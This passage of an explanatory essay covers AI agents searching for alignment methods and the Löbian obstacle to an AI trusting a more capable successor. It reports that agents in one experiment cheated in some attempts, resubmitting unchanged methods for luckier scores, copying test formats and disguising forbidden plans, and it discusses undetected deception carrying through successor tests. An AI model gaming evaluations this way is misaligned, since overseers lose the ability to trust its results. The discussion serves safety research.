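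Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. On each of the seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than those that chose their own direction.

This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points above the average. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.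 Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct and conclude that agents can search through many methods, which people can then refine.

Another experiment came closer to testing a designer less capable than its system. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was only slightly more capable on a general index. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of roughly 2,400 examples had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet chose the examples by repeatedly using the same kind of test, so the 65% may overstate how much the model improved elsewhere.

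Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as successes came from detected cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision about which suspicious attempts counted, so it could have missed the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

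People had already identified these ten problems and built tests for them, which is much of what Wentworth thinks an ignorant client can't do. For a new or very rare problem, the agents would have no score to improve. They could make far fewer attempts to fix a problem that appeared only after days of work. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their results are good evidence for Leike's approach where reliable tests exist, but don't show how to create such tests for a system people can't understand.

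### Trusting a more capable successor

If AI systems design their own successors, they will be in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers, who could expect it to win but could not predict its moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this kind of reasoning in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The designer has to reason about the criterion its successor will use, without knowing which actions will meet it. For example, the designer might be confident that its successor will keep a reactor at a safe temperature without knowing which valves it will open.

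Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to doing this by proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same policy, and might reason as follows:

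1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Anything T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by examining the successor's code. The second step fails because, as the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove.

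Let P be "opening valve 7 is safe", and suppose that opening it would cause an explosion. If T could prove step 2 for P, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove P, even though P is false. The same reasoning applies to every sentence, so a system that could prove step 2 for all of them would prove everything, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. An agent with a consistent system therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in exactly the same way.

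One partial solution is to give the first agent a stronger proof system than its successor. Adding an axiom to T that T's proofs are correct produces a stronger system, T₁. Adding the same kind of axiom for T₁ produces T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, but the 100th successor uses T and cannot approve another in this way. Each successor also has a weaker proof system than the one before, which is an odd requirement for agents that are supposed to improve.

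Another approach replaces proof with probability. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) how an idealised reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved, and learn to trust the probabilities it will assign later. This avoids the demand for certainty that causes the problem in step 2. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

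Löb's theorem probably doesn't limit trained networks in this way. They don't usually choose actions by searching for proofs, and the companies that build them rely on tests and experience. A person can trust a colleague's arithmetic without proving that arithmetic is consistent. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a language model couldn't design a good successor. It does show that even an agent that reasons perfectly can't have one attractive form of complete assurance.

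Without proof, errors can accumulate from one successor to the next. If each new system has an independent 1% chance of acquiring a harmful aim that nobody notices, the chance of avoiding this for 20 generations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The risks may not be independent, though. If the first system overlooks a certain kind of deception and designs tests that don't detect it, each of its successors could pass those tests and then use them to approve the next.
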